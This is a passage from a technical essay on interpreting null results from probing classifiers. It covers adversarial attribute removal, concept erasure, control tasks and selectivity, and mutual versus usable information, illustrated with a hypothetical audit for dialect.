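The usual choice of a linear probe has some justification. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) accepts that richer probes can reveal information that linear ones miss, but warns that a sufficiently flexible probe may succeed through its own power and not because of anything in the representation. It therefore asks which nonlinear families are principled. In preliminary experiments, *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that nonlinear probes were more accurate but led to the same conclusions. However, that study compared models and layers with one another. Such a comparison can still hold if every score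 rises by a similar amount, but a claim that a feature is absent fails if a richer probe raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trains both kinds of probe at every layer, which takes little compute and at least exposes a gap between them.

### A detector that the model was trained to defeat

Some developers try to remove an attribute by training the network against a probe, and they may take chance-level probe accuracy as proof of success. Elazar and Goldberg tested that inference in 2018 on the tweets described earlier, where a probe on an ordinary sentiment classifier had predicted the race label correctly 64.5% of the time.

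Their encoder read a tweet word by word and turned it into a vector. A small classifier with one hidden layer was trained to predict the sentiment from the vector, and another of the same design, the adversary, to predict the race label. They trained all three together on about 166,000 tweets, balanced so that a random guess would get 50% on either label.

The researchers used gradient reversal to train the encoder to help the first classifier and hinder the second. Ordinary training calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then moves the weight in the direction that reduces it. The adversary's own weights moved in this way. But a layer between the encoder and the adversary passed the vector forward unchanged and multiplied the correction coming back by −λ, where λ is a positive number. This pushed the encoder's weights in the direction that increased the adversary's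 error. If *L*(sentiment) and *L*(race) are the two losses, the adversary minimised *L*(race), while the encoder minimised *L*(sentiment) − λ*L*(race).

The adversary's accuracy soon dropped to about 50% and fluctuated there for the rest of training. After 50 passes through the data, it was 49.0%. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new probe, which they called the attacker, on its vectors. The attacker had the same architecture, training data and test data as the adversary, but it reached 56.0%. On 10,000 test tweets, a probe that guesses would almost never score more than two points away from 50%.

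They repeated the experiment with other attributes and with a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user. The table gives the attacker's accuracy with and without adversarial training. The adversary's accuracy ended at around 50% in every row.

| Main task | Attribute | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
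| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training lowered the attacker's score for gender and age by only about two points, although the adversary's score suggested that no information about either remained.

The attackers also succeeded when the researchers trained and tested them entirely within the training tweets, so their success cannot be fully explained by the encoder and adversary failing to generalise to other tweets. The race attacker did better still, at 59.7%, on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. Some of the remaining signal seems to have come from rare words, perhaps because training had seldom adjusted their vectors. Tweets that the attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers disagreed.

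Strengthening the adversary had uneven effects, and no setting removed the attribute completely. On the sentiment task, the researchers increased the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, but every larger version left the attacker's accuracy above 56.0%. On the age task, 500 units lowered it to 54.3%, but 5,000 units left it at 60.2%, slightly higher than with no adversary. Larger values of λ reduced leakage in some settings, but at λ = 5 the sentiment classifier never got above 50%. Training five adversaries at once gave the lowest attacker accuracy for race on the sentiment task, 54.8%, but with ten, the model could not learn the main task. When the researchers skewed the data so that race and sentiment were correlated, the attacker's accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% with one, and 58.6% with five. Larger hidden layers did worse on this data, leaving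 the attacker at 63.8% to 69.4%.

A null result from the adversary is weak evidence because the encoder was trained to produce it. The encoder can defeat the adversary without deleting dialect, by storing it in a form that the adversary's current weights misclassify. For example, one number in the vector might be +1 for AAE and −1 for SAE. Once the adversary has learned this rule, the encoder can swap the signs, which makes the adversary wrong about every post. By the time the adversary has relearned the rule, the encoder can swap them again. Averaged over training, the adversary would be right about half the time, yet a fresh probe trained on the frozen encoder would be right every time, because the signs no longer change.

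An adversary that ends near 50% whether or not dialect remains has almost no power, so its failure is very weak evidence that dialect is gone. Elazar and Goldberg advise developers to verify removal with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data. They mention a 2018 system for private text representations whose developers had reported only the adversary's score. If a new attacker also failed, that would still be an ordinary null result, which any of the five causes of a miss could explain.

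### Removing one direction out of many

A method for removing a feature can also make its own test unreliable, even when no one is trying to fool the test. Word embeddings place words with similar uses near one another. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by its position along a single direction, roughly the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Their method set that position to zero for every word that is not inherently gendered. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues trained new embeddings, called GN-GloVe, that concentrated gender in one coordinate, which users could then drop. Both methods greatly reduced the bias as Bolukbasi and colleagues had measured it.

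Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for gender elsewhere in the vectors. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, according to the original embeddings, and clustered the treated vectors into two groups without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words after the first method, down from 99.9% before treatment, and for 85.6% after GN-GloVe, down from 100%. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 88.88% after the first method and 96.53% after GN-GloVe, compared with more than 98% on the untreated embeddings in both cases.

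The treatment had left the relations between words largely intact. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so its stereotype could still be inferred from its neighbors. The words tested were the most biased in the vocabulary, so the percentages would probably be lower for ordinary ones.

The clustering result suggests that gender was still linearly separable and had not moved into some nonlinear form. The algorithm, *k*-means, divides two clusters with a flat boundary, so a linear classifier in a different direction could have sorted 92.5% of those words. The original test, which found nothing, had checked only one linear classifier.

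Later removal methods can block every linear probe, a property called linear guardedness. But *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that a nonlinear probe can still retrieve an attribute after linear removal, and *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) makes the same criticism of existing methods generally. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even the linear guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the removal, so a linear probe may beat chance on new data. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which again tested gender in GloVe embeddings, among other things, reports that the accuracy of nonlinear probes fell almost to chance in some settings. The attribute became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions of the vector.

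Some researchers now run the second probe themselves. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tests its edited representations with new nonlinear probes and with separate linear probes within each task class. It cautions that its results do not guarantee complete removal.

### Removal guided by a probe that uses the wrong feature

All these methods assume that a successful probe has found the attribute. In the previous section's experiment from *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, by Kumar, Tan and Sharma, a probe succeeded by using a correlated feature because the attribute's own feature was missing. The paper also proves that a linear probe may give weight to the correlated feature even when the attribute's own feature is present and identifies every example correctly.

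Suppose, for example, that a representation holds two numbers. The first is positive for posts in SAE and negative for posts in AAE, with magnitude 3 if the dialect markers are strong and 1 if they are weak. The second is +1 for posts with positive sentiment and −1 for posts with negative sentiment. Among the weakly marked posts, all those in SAE have positive sentiment and all those in AAE have negative sentiment. The strongly marked posts include every combination of dialect and sentiment.

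The first number alone gives the dialect of every post. But when a straight boundary can separate the data, the usual way of training a linear probe tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the one farthest from the nearest example. If the probe uses only the first number, the nearest posts are the weakly marked ones, at a distance of 1. If it weighs both numbers equally, the nearest posts are √2 away, or about 1.41. Both probes are 100% accurate, but training favours the one that puts half its weight on sentiment.

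Null-space projection, a common removal method, deletes from each vector whatever lies along the probe's direction. With equal weights, that means subtracting the average of the two numbers from each of them:

| Post | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Weak SAE, positive | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Strong SAE, positive | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Strong SAE, negative | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Weak AAE, negative | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
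| Strong AAE, negative | (−3, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Strong AAE, positive | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

Before the removal, a sentiment classifier that used only the sign of the second number was always right, regardless of dialect. Afterwards, it labels every strongly marked SAE post negative and every strongly marked AAE post positive, so its answers on these posts depend entirely on dialect. The method normally repeats the removal step until its probes can no longer detect dialect. Here, a second step would delete the only remaining direction and turn every vector into (0, 0). This would remove all information about dialect, but also all information about sentiment.

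Kumar and colleagues saw both effects in experiments with real encoders, which did not necessarily satisfy the assumptions of their proofs. They began with classifiers that did not use the unwanted attribute, so a sound removal method should have left them unchanged. In one task, the classifier decided whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Repeated projection reduced that classifier to random guessing whenever the attribute and the task label were correlated, and it lowered the accuracy of the two Twitter classifiers to below 60%.

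Developers sometimes stop the projection as soon as performance on the main task begins to drop. In a synthetic task where the attribute and the label agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier was more sensitive to the attribute at that point than before removal began. Changing the attribute in the text shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

Adversarial removal has a related flaw. The paper constructs two encoders, one that discards the attribute and one that keeps some of it, and the adversary is equally accurate on both. The encoder that keeps the attribute can separate the task labels by a wider margin, so training may select it. In the experiments, adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words without eliminating it, and produced no significant reduction on the Twitter tasks. It also caused a classifier that had ignored negation words to start using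 them.

These proofs concern linear probes on a fixed representation with neatly separated features, but probes on ordinary networks also rely on correlates of the target concept. For each of 148 concepts, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected images that a probe had wrongly classified as containing the concept, such as horseless images classified as containing a horse. They then trained a second probe for the concept, using only these false positives as its positive examples. On real examples, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy and the ordinary probes 81%. Much of what the ordinary probes had learned was therefore probably the concepts' usual surroundings.

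Correlation also makes it hard to know what probe accuracy to expect after a successful removal. On the company's skewed data, a probe could still predict dialect with 80% accuracy from sentiment alone after a perfect removal. Kumar and colleagues found that the probe's accuracy after adversarial training stopped falling at about this level, but a representation that still held the attribute could equally produce the same score. For a related reason, they question how Elazar and Goldberg judged failure, since the classifier may no longer use an attribute that an attacker can still read.

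## Control tasks and what they say about a failed probe

An auditor might try to overturn a null result by training the richest probe she can, but many researchers avoid this because a rich probe can succeed for the wrong reason. As Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves its input. The probe's success may then reflect what it learned from its own labelled examples rather than what the network had computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the paper, compares this to training a network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, which doesn't mean that the camera has learned to recognise objects.

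### A random tag for every word

Hewitt and Liang studied part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. They used a standard English corpus with 45 tags and probed the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector depending on the rest of the sentence. To find out how much a probe could learn by itself, they built a control task, meaning a task with randomly assigned labels that a probe can solve only by memorising:

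1. List every distinct word in the corpus. "Dog" counts once, however often it occurs.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word, with common tags more likely, so that the mix of labels resembles the real one.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" drew "preposition", it is a preposition everywhere.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict the random tags, and score it on held-out sentences.

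ELMo could not have learned these tags, because they did not exist when it was trained. But a probe that can identify a word from its vector can memorise that word's tag and apply it in new sentences. It can only guess the tags of words missing from its training sentences.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives some of Hewitt and Liang's results, with selectivity in percentage points. They calculated selectivity before rounding.

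| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The small gain on the real tags may therefore have come from the probe's greater ability to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real tags and made the probe much more selective. Penalising large weights or training on fewer sentences could also improve selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

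### Low selectivity is not absence

In a second task, the probe had to find each word's grammatical parent, such as the verb that a subject belongs to. For the control, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer found the right parent for 92.3% of words but scored 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was −0.7. This doesn't show that the representation lacked information about grammar, because a simpler probe on the same vectors was 89.0% accurate, with a selectivity of 6.6.

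Selectivity can be low because the real score is low or because the control score is high. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which tracks what language models encode as they train, reports negative selectivity for two properties of a word's place in the grammatical structure of its sentence. It attributes this to the fact that these properties depend on context, while the control label depends on the word's identity, which is easy to read from the vector. Barez and colleagues interpret low selectivity as uncertainty about what the probe used, which is a much weaker conclusion than that the property is absent.

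In the dialect audit, the probe scored 51% on balanced posts. The auditor could build a control task by assigning each word a random dialect and labelling each post with the dialect of its last word, where she recorded the vector. Suppose the same kind of linear probe scores 85% on these labels. The selectivity is then −34 points, from which she learns no more about dialect than she did from the 51%. The 85% is more useful because it shows that training works and that she hasn't scrambled the vectors. But a linear probe that can memorise words may still be unable to read dialect from two numbers that carry it only jointly, so the model could still encode dialect that way.

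Researchers sometimes cite low selectivity as evidence that a feature is absent. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probed five versions of a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. Selectivity was above 25 points in every version at one position in the model, but below 10 at another. The paper calls the low result consistent with that position carrying "no answer-specific structure", but it is also consistent with structure that a linear probe cannot detect.

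In one case, though, selectivity cast doubt on an apparent null result. Hewitt and Liang trained probes with one hidden layer to predict parts of speech from ELMo's second layer and from a baseline network whose context-processing layers had random weights. Accuracy was 97.0% on ELMo and 97.1% on the baseline, which might suggest that ELMo's second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity was 8.8 on ELMo and only 1.6 on the baseline. Word identity was harder to read from ELMo's vectors, so they argued that the probe must have used something else that ELMo had learned. The control task helped here because the baseline was very accurate for reasons that had little to do with learned grammar. The control task would not have helped with a probe that scored no better than a constant guess.

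### Fewer false alarms, more misses

An auditor who chooses a weaker probe for its selectivity risks missing more of the features that models have learned. The next table gives invented figures for two probes that an auditor tries on 200 models whose contents she already knows. Half of the models have learned a separate feature for dialect. The other half hold only traces of each post's words, from which a probe can sometimes learn to predict the dialect.

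| Probe (invented figures) | Typical selectivity | Detections in 100 models with a dialect feature | Detections in 100 models without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17 points | 60 | 5 |
| One hidden layer | 3 points | 95 | 40 |

The linear probe is better for showing that a feature is present. When it detects dialect, the model has a dialect feature in 60 of 65 cases (92%), compared with 95 of 135 (70%) for the richer probe. But a null result is more reliable when it comes from the richer probe. When that probe finds nothing, 5 of 65 models (8%) have the feature anyway, compared with 40 of 135 (30%) for the linear probe.

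Hewitt and Liang were mainly trying to avoid false positives, whereas a company that wants to call its model clean should worry more about false negatives. The company might not regard the richer probe's 40 extra detections as false. If it wants to know whether anyone could recover dialect from the vectors, a probe's success in inferring dialect from traces of words is evidence that they could.

The auditor can also run both probes, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) did with networks trained on artificial tasks such as tracking parity. Its control probes, trained on labels shuffled between sequences, stayed at their baselines, which suggests that the real probes did not succeed by memorising. When a linear probe scored only 0.560 and 0.572 at two layers, the researchers tried a probe with one hidden layer, which scored 0.525 and 0.517. They concluded that the linear restriction had not caused the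 poor result. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a large enough hidden layer can reproduce any linear rule. If the second probe could do so, its lower scores mean that training missed at least one better rule, and it may have missed others.

### Objections to the control task

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject limits on probe complexity. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, for which the best-performing probe is always preferable. They also object to the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere. The best possible probe for such a task is a look-up table that returns the tag it saw in training and guesses the most common tag for any new word. An auditor who selects for low control accuracy therefore favours probes that memorise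 poorly. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to do so, since people also memorise words when they learn a language.

The two sides disagree about how to interpret one kind of mistake. Hewitt and Liang noticed that probes with a hidden layer often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspected that these probes were combining separate signs of "plural" and "name" in a way that linear probes could not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the probes with a hidden layer made fewer mistakes overall and so were less likely to mislead. The overall accuracies were 97.3% and 97.2%, which are too close for this argument to give either side much support.

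Pimentel and colleagues prefer what they call a control function. It keeps the real labels and simplifies the representation, for instance by replacing each vector with one that depends only on the word and not its sentence. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) argued that the two methods are nearly equivalent if both use cross-entropy loss and perfectly random controls. For a control task, they derived a relation that can be written as:

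control loss − real loss = *I* − (*s* − *s*′) + constant

Here *I* is the mutual information between the representation and the attribute. The shortfalls *s* and *s*′ measure how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the best possible ones on the real task and the control task, respectively. The constant is zero if the real and random labels occur in the same proportions. Control functions give an error of the same form.

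This relation shows why a control task can't settle a null result. If the probe does no better on the real labels than on perfectly random ones, the left side is zero, and *I* equals *s* − *s*′. The representation might hold no information, or it might hold some that the probe missed. Zhu and Rudzicz acknowledge that neither shortfall can be computed.

Their derivation also assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not, since probes predicted them with up to 94.1% accuracy. Zhu and Rudzicz then compared the two criteria on more than 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish. The rank correlations between the criteria were only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 would mean the same ranking. Zhu and Rudzicz concluded that the criteria "highly agree" because these correlations are about as high as those between the accuracy and cross-entropy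 versions of a single criterion, but they are low in absolute terms.

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) questioned whether the control score measures the probe at all. They froze GPT-2, an early large language model, and trained only a prefix of 200 vectors, placed before the input so that the model itself, rather than a separate classifier, would output the tag. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, first on the trained model and then on a copy with random weights.

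| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Hidden-layer probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

By selectivity, the prefix was the worst of the three, at 19.80 points. But on the random network it barely beat the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag, so it seemed to learn less by itself than either ordinary probe. The last column shows why these results conflict. If control accuracy depended only on a method's ability to memorise, it should have been the same on both networks, but it was lower on the random network for all three methods, by nearly 67 points for the prefix. A high control score therefore partly reflects how clearly the representation preserves word identity. An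 auditor who compares selectivity across layers or models may be measuring differences in how well they preserve word identity instead of anything about the attribute.

### The case for a limited probe

Hewitt and Liang emphasised that a probe's score depends on both the probe and the representation. They explained differences between ELMo's layers by how easily a probe could read word identity from each. They did not recommend the weakest probe for every task. On the parent-finding task, the most accurate probes had hidden layers even after tuning for selectivity, and Hewitt and Liang took this as a sign that the simpler probe could not extract some grammatical information.

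Their method also helps show how easily a property can be accessed in a representation, which the richest probe can't do. According to the blog post, a successful probe shows that the representation has features that predict the property, that a stated family of functions can use them after training in a stated way on stated data, and that they work better on new examples than the features of a baseline representation. Pimentel and colleagues accept ease of access as a legitimate reading of such experiments. They also accept that simple probes may reveal whether information is in a form that later stages can easily use, although they note that nobody had defined "easy" rigorously.

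A null result from a limited probe can therefore support only a narrow claim, such as "a linear probe trained on 20,000 posts did not find dialect at this layer". The rest of the network may easily extract a feature that the probe could not. In the parity example, two hidden units are enough to combine the two bits, and the layers after the probed one may have thousands.

### Control labels for positions in a chain of reasoning

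Other researchers have adapted the control labels to the shortcut they are concerned about. *Excess Separability* adds a second control, the strongest possible classifier built from surface differences between the two sets of texts. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had to deal with a shortcut based on position.

They studied two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 25 tasks. Each model first wrote out its reasoning. The researchers then copied the model's internal state at each point of that reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" if it wasn't. Linear probes could usually tell recovering states from failed ones, with an average AUC of 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. But states from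 early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe might only be detecting how far into the reasoning a state occurred.

Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls from positions, because word-based random labels would not have tested whether position alone explains the probes' success. The first control gives all states at a given position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by working out the position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can do no better than learn each position's success rate. For LLaMA, the control probes had average AUCs of 0.62 and 0.55, well below the original probes' 0.84, and Qwen's results were similar. Position alone therefore does not explain the probes' success.

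The controls are much less informative about the study's one near-null result. On a set of yes-or-no questions about causes, the probe for Qwen had an AUC of 0.524, and its selectivity was −0.021 against the first control and 0.042 against the second. For each question, the researchers also averaged the recovering and failed states separately and used the difference to steer the model's state before it answered. Accuracy on this task rose from 56% to 86%. The model could not have achieved this unaided, because the researchers had used the correct answers to label the states. But the two kinds of state evidently differed in a way that affected its output, even though an auditor might have concluded from the probe and control results that they were the same.

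One possible explanation is that a recovering state carries "yes" on some questions and "no" on others. Whether a state recovers the answer would then depend jointly on what it carries and which answer is correct, as in the parity problem. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the probe for Navigate, another two-answer task, had an AUC of 0.78.

Both controls could show whether the probe had found anything beyond position, but neither contained a known difference between states that a working probe should find. Testing whether a probe misses signals requires planting one, and this helps only if the audit can detect the planted signal. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) tried a synthetic control of this kind and could not establish useful statistical power even for the largest shift it tested. It therefore did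 not treat its non-significant results as evidence that a moderate signal was absent.

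## What mutual information and usable information say about a null result

Pimentel and colleagues argued against limiting probe complexity by using an exact relation between a probe's loss and the information in a representation. The same relation shows how much a failed probe leaves unresolved.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures surprise in bits. An outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of surprise, which is 1 bit for one side of a fair coin and 3 bits for a one-in-eight chance. The entropy of an attribute is its average surprise. On a balanced set of posts, dialect has an entropy of 1 bit. If 80% of the posts were in SAE, the entropy would be 0.72 bits, because a post's dialect would be easier to guess.

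Most probes output a probability for each label as well as a guess. Cross-entropy is the average surprise calculated with those probabilities in place of the true ones. The surprise for a post is 0.32 bits if the probe gave its actual dialect an 80% chance and 2.32 bits if the probe gave it 20%, so confident mistakes raise the average a lot. On balanced posts, a probe that always answers 50% has a cross-entropy of exactly 1 bit.

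A probe would achieve the lowest possible cross-entropy if it output the true probability of each dialect given the vector. This minimum is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the dialect that remains for an ideal observer who has seen the vector. Mutual information is the dialect's entropy minus this conditional entropy. For two equally common dialects, it ranges from 0 bits, if the vector contains no information about the dialect, to 1 bit, if the vector always determines the dialect.

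### What a probe's loss can prove

Let *R* be the representation of a randomly chosen post and *Z* its dialect. Write *p* for the true probability of that dialect given the vector, and *q* for the probability that the probe gives it. Nobody knows *p*, but for every post the rules of logarithms give:

−log₂ *p* = −log₂ *q* − log₂(*p*/*q*)

Now average over all posts. The left side becomes the conditional entropy, and the first term on the right becomes the probe's cross-entropy. The average of log₂(*p*/*q*) is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Substituting all this into the definition of mutual information gives the identity behind Pimentel and colleagues' argument:

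*I*(*Z*; *R*) = *H*(*Z*) − cross-entropy + gap

Here *H*(*Z*) is the entropy of dialect and the gap is the divergence. The auditor knows the entropy and can estimate the cross-entropy, but the gap depends on the unknown *p*. Since the gap cannot be negative, the entropy minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the information the representation holds about dialect, but the probe's loss never gives an upper bound.

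The table applies this to three probes on balanced posts.

| Probe | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Lower bound on information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 63% confident in its guess | 63% | 0.95 bits | 0.05 bits |
| Always 80% confident in its guess | 65% | 1.02 bits | −0.02 bits |
| Always answers 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |

The overconfident probe is the most accurate of the three, but its lower bound is −0.02 bits. Information cannot be negative, so this bound does not show whether the feature is present or absent. If the auditor lowered the probe's stated confidence from 80% to 65% without changing its guesses, its cross-entropy would drop to 0.93 bits and the bound would rise to 0.07 bits.

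A linear probe trained on the parity problem always answers 50%. Its lower bound on the mutual information is therefore zero, although the true value is 1 bit because the two bits together determine the attribute.

These figures assume that the true expected cross-entropy is known, but an auditor has to estimate it from a limited number of posts. With 1,000 held-out posts, the estimate for the 63% probe would usually fall within about 0.02 bits of 0.95, which keeps the bound above zero. With 100 posts, the margin is about 0.07 bits, so a measured cross-entropy of 0.95 would no longer prove that the vector contains any information about the feature.

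Replacing the classifier with an estimator of mutual information doesn't remove the problem. In *Bird's Eye*, Hou and Sachan (2021) trained a neural network to estimate how much information word vectors hold about the grammatical structure of a sentence. The network's training objective is a lower bound on that information, so the estimate can fall short. To correct for this, they subtracted the estimate for random vectors, where the true value is zero. But that estimate was less than a thousandth of their scale's maximum, so subtracting it changes very little. A method can also be accurate on random vectors and still miss much of the information in real ones.

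### The best of fifty probes

The identity explains why Pimentel and colleagues always prefer the best-performing probe, which leaves the smallest gap and so gives the tightest bound. But an auditor who knows which probe did best still doesn't know how large that gap is.

Their own results show the gap can be substantial. They probed BERT, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech in eleven languages and compared it with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks with randomly chosen settings, kept the one that did best on validation data, and measured its cross-entropy on separate test data. BERT's vectors should reveal at least as much about part of speech as fastText's, because they reflect both the word and its context.

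In six of the eleven languages, however, the probe on BERT did no better than the one on fastText. In Turkish, the BERT probe's cross-entropy was 0.36 bits, compared with 0.23 for the fastText probe. An ideal observer of BERT's vectors would have had at most 0.23 bits of uncertainty left. Apart from sampling error, then, the best of 50 probes missed at least 0.13 bits of information that BERT's vectors contained.

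### Why zero information is an unlikely finding

By the data-processing inequality, the output of a computation cannot have more mutual information with an attribute than its input does. A network computes its representation from the post, so the representation cannot hold more information about dialect than the post does.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that a representation also normally holds no less information about an attribute than the sentence does. If every word in every context gets a different vector, an ideal observer could recover the original sentence from the vector. They consider this assumption mild because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, although they ignore the limited precision with which computers store numbers. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well sentences reveal the attribute, which is a fact about language and would be the same for any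 network that kept its inputs distinct.

The claim that "the representation holds no information about dialect" is therefore unprovable, and for most networks it is probably false. Elazar and Goldberg's classifier predicted the race label from the text of tweets with 83.9% accuracy. On balanced data, that implies the tweets contain at least 0.36 bits of information about the label. If their adversarially trained encoder still gave each tweet a different vector, its vectors held at least 0.36 bits too. The attacker's 56.0% accuracy implies a lower bound of only about 0.01 bits.

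### An encrypted message

The ideal observer in these arguments has unlimited computing power, which no auditor has. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but someone with an ordinary computer learns nothing from them.

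Their more exact version uses RSA, an encryption scheme with a public encryption key. An observer with unlimited computing power could convert plain text into encrypted text and back, so the two have the same mutual information with any label. But a program that can predict the label from plain text will do barely better than guessing on the encrypted text.

Suppose a network's representation were an RSA-encrypted copy of the post. It would hold all of the post's information about dialect, but any probe the auditor could feasibly train would have accuracy near 50% and cross-entropy near 1 bit. More layers or more labelled posts would not help at any realistic scale.

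A sentiment classifier is unlikely to learn RSA, and its later layers could not decrypt the post either unless training had somehow given them the key. If it had, the network would contain a working decoder that the auditor's probe family lacked. A company should therefore conclude little from mutual information alone, because a representation can contain a lot of information that only the network can decode, or that neither the network nor the auditor can.

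### Usable information

Xu and colleagues propose to measure information relative to what an observer can compute. They choose a family *V* of predictors, such as all linear probes, and define usable information (which they call predictive *V*-information) as:

*I*ᵥ(*R* → *Z*) = *H*ᵥ(*Z*) − *H*ᵥ(*Z* | *R*)

The last term is the lowest expected cross-entropy that the family can achieve when its members are given the vector, and *H*ᵥ(*Z*) is the lowest it can achieve without the vector. The definition requires that members be able to ignore the vector, as a linear probe does when all its weights are zero. This ensures that usable information is never negative and is zero if the representation and the attribute are independent. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

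In the parity problem, the representation has 1 bit of mutual information with the attribute and zero usable information for linear probes. Giving the probes a hidden layer of two units raises the usable information to 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes more generally that a representation that encodes an attribute in a highly nonlinear form may have high total information but little that a linear predictor can use.

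Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that encrypting a text lowers its usable information and decrypting it raises it. Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it matches what neural networks seem to do. An image's pixels already contain all the information about the image that the network will ever have, but a simple classifier can do much more with the features that later layers compute. The arrow in the formula is also deliberate, since predicting Y from X can be easy even when predicting X from Y is very hard.

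### An upper bound for a whole family

An auditor can put an upper limit on usable information, which a probe's loss could not do for mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that if the family is simple enough, the value measured on a sample is close to the true one. Let the measured value, *Î*ᵥ, be the result of replacing both expected cross-entropies with the lowest averages that the family can reach on *N* labelled posts. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ:

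|*I*ᵥ − *Î*ᵥ| ≤ 4*C* + 2*B*√(2 ln(1/δ)/*N*)

The theorem uses natural logarithms, so dividing a result by 0.693 converts it to bits. *B* limits how extreme the family's probabilities may be. *C* is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its members can match random plus and minus signs assigned to *N* posts. Like a control task, it measures the capacity to fit noise. For many families it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*.

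Suppose the auditor has 20,000 posts and wants 95% confidence, so δ is 0.025. She limits the weights of her linear probes so that every probe gives each dialect at least about a 14% chance, which makes *B* equal to 2. The second term is then 0.11 bits. If she measures 0.01 bits of usable information, she can report with 95% confidence that no probe in this family extracts more information about dialect than 0.12 bits plus the complexity term.

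The theorem covers infinitely many probes, including all those she never trained, because probes with similar weights make similar predictions, so a simple family has only limited ways to behave differently on new posts.

But the limit is loose. A probe with 70% accuracy and 70% confidence in each prediction also extracts about 0.12 bits, so the audit hasn't ruled one out. With 2 million posts, the second term would drop to 0.011 bits, roughly what a probe with 56% accuracy extracts. The theorem covers the worst case. The actual error may be much smaller, but the auditor would need another argument to show that.

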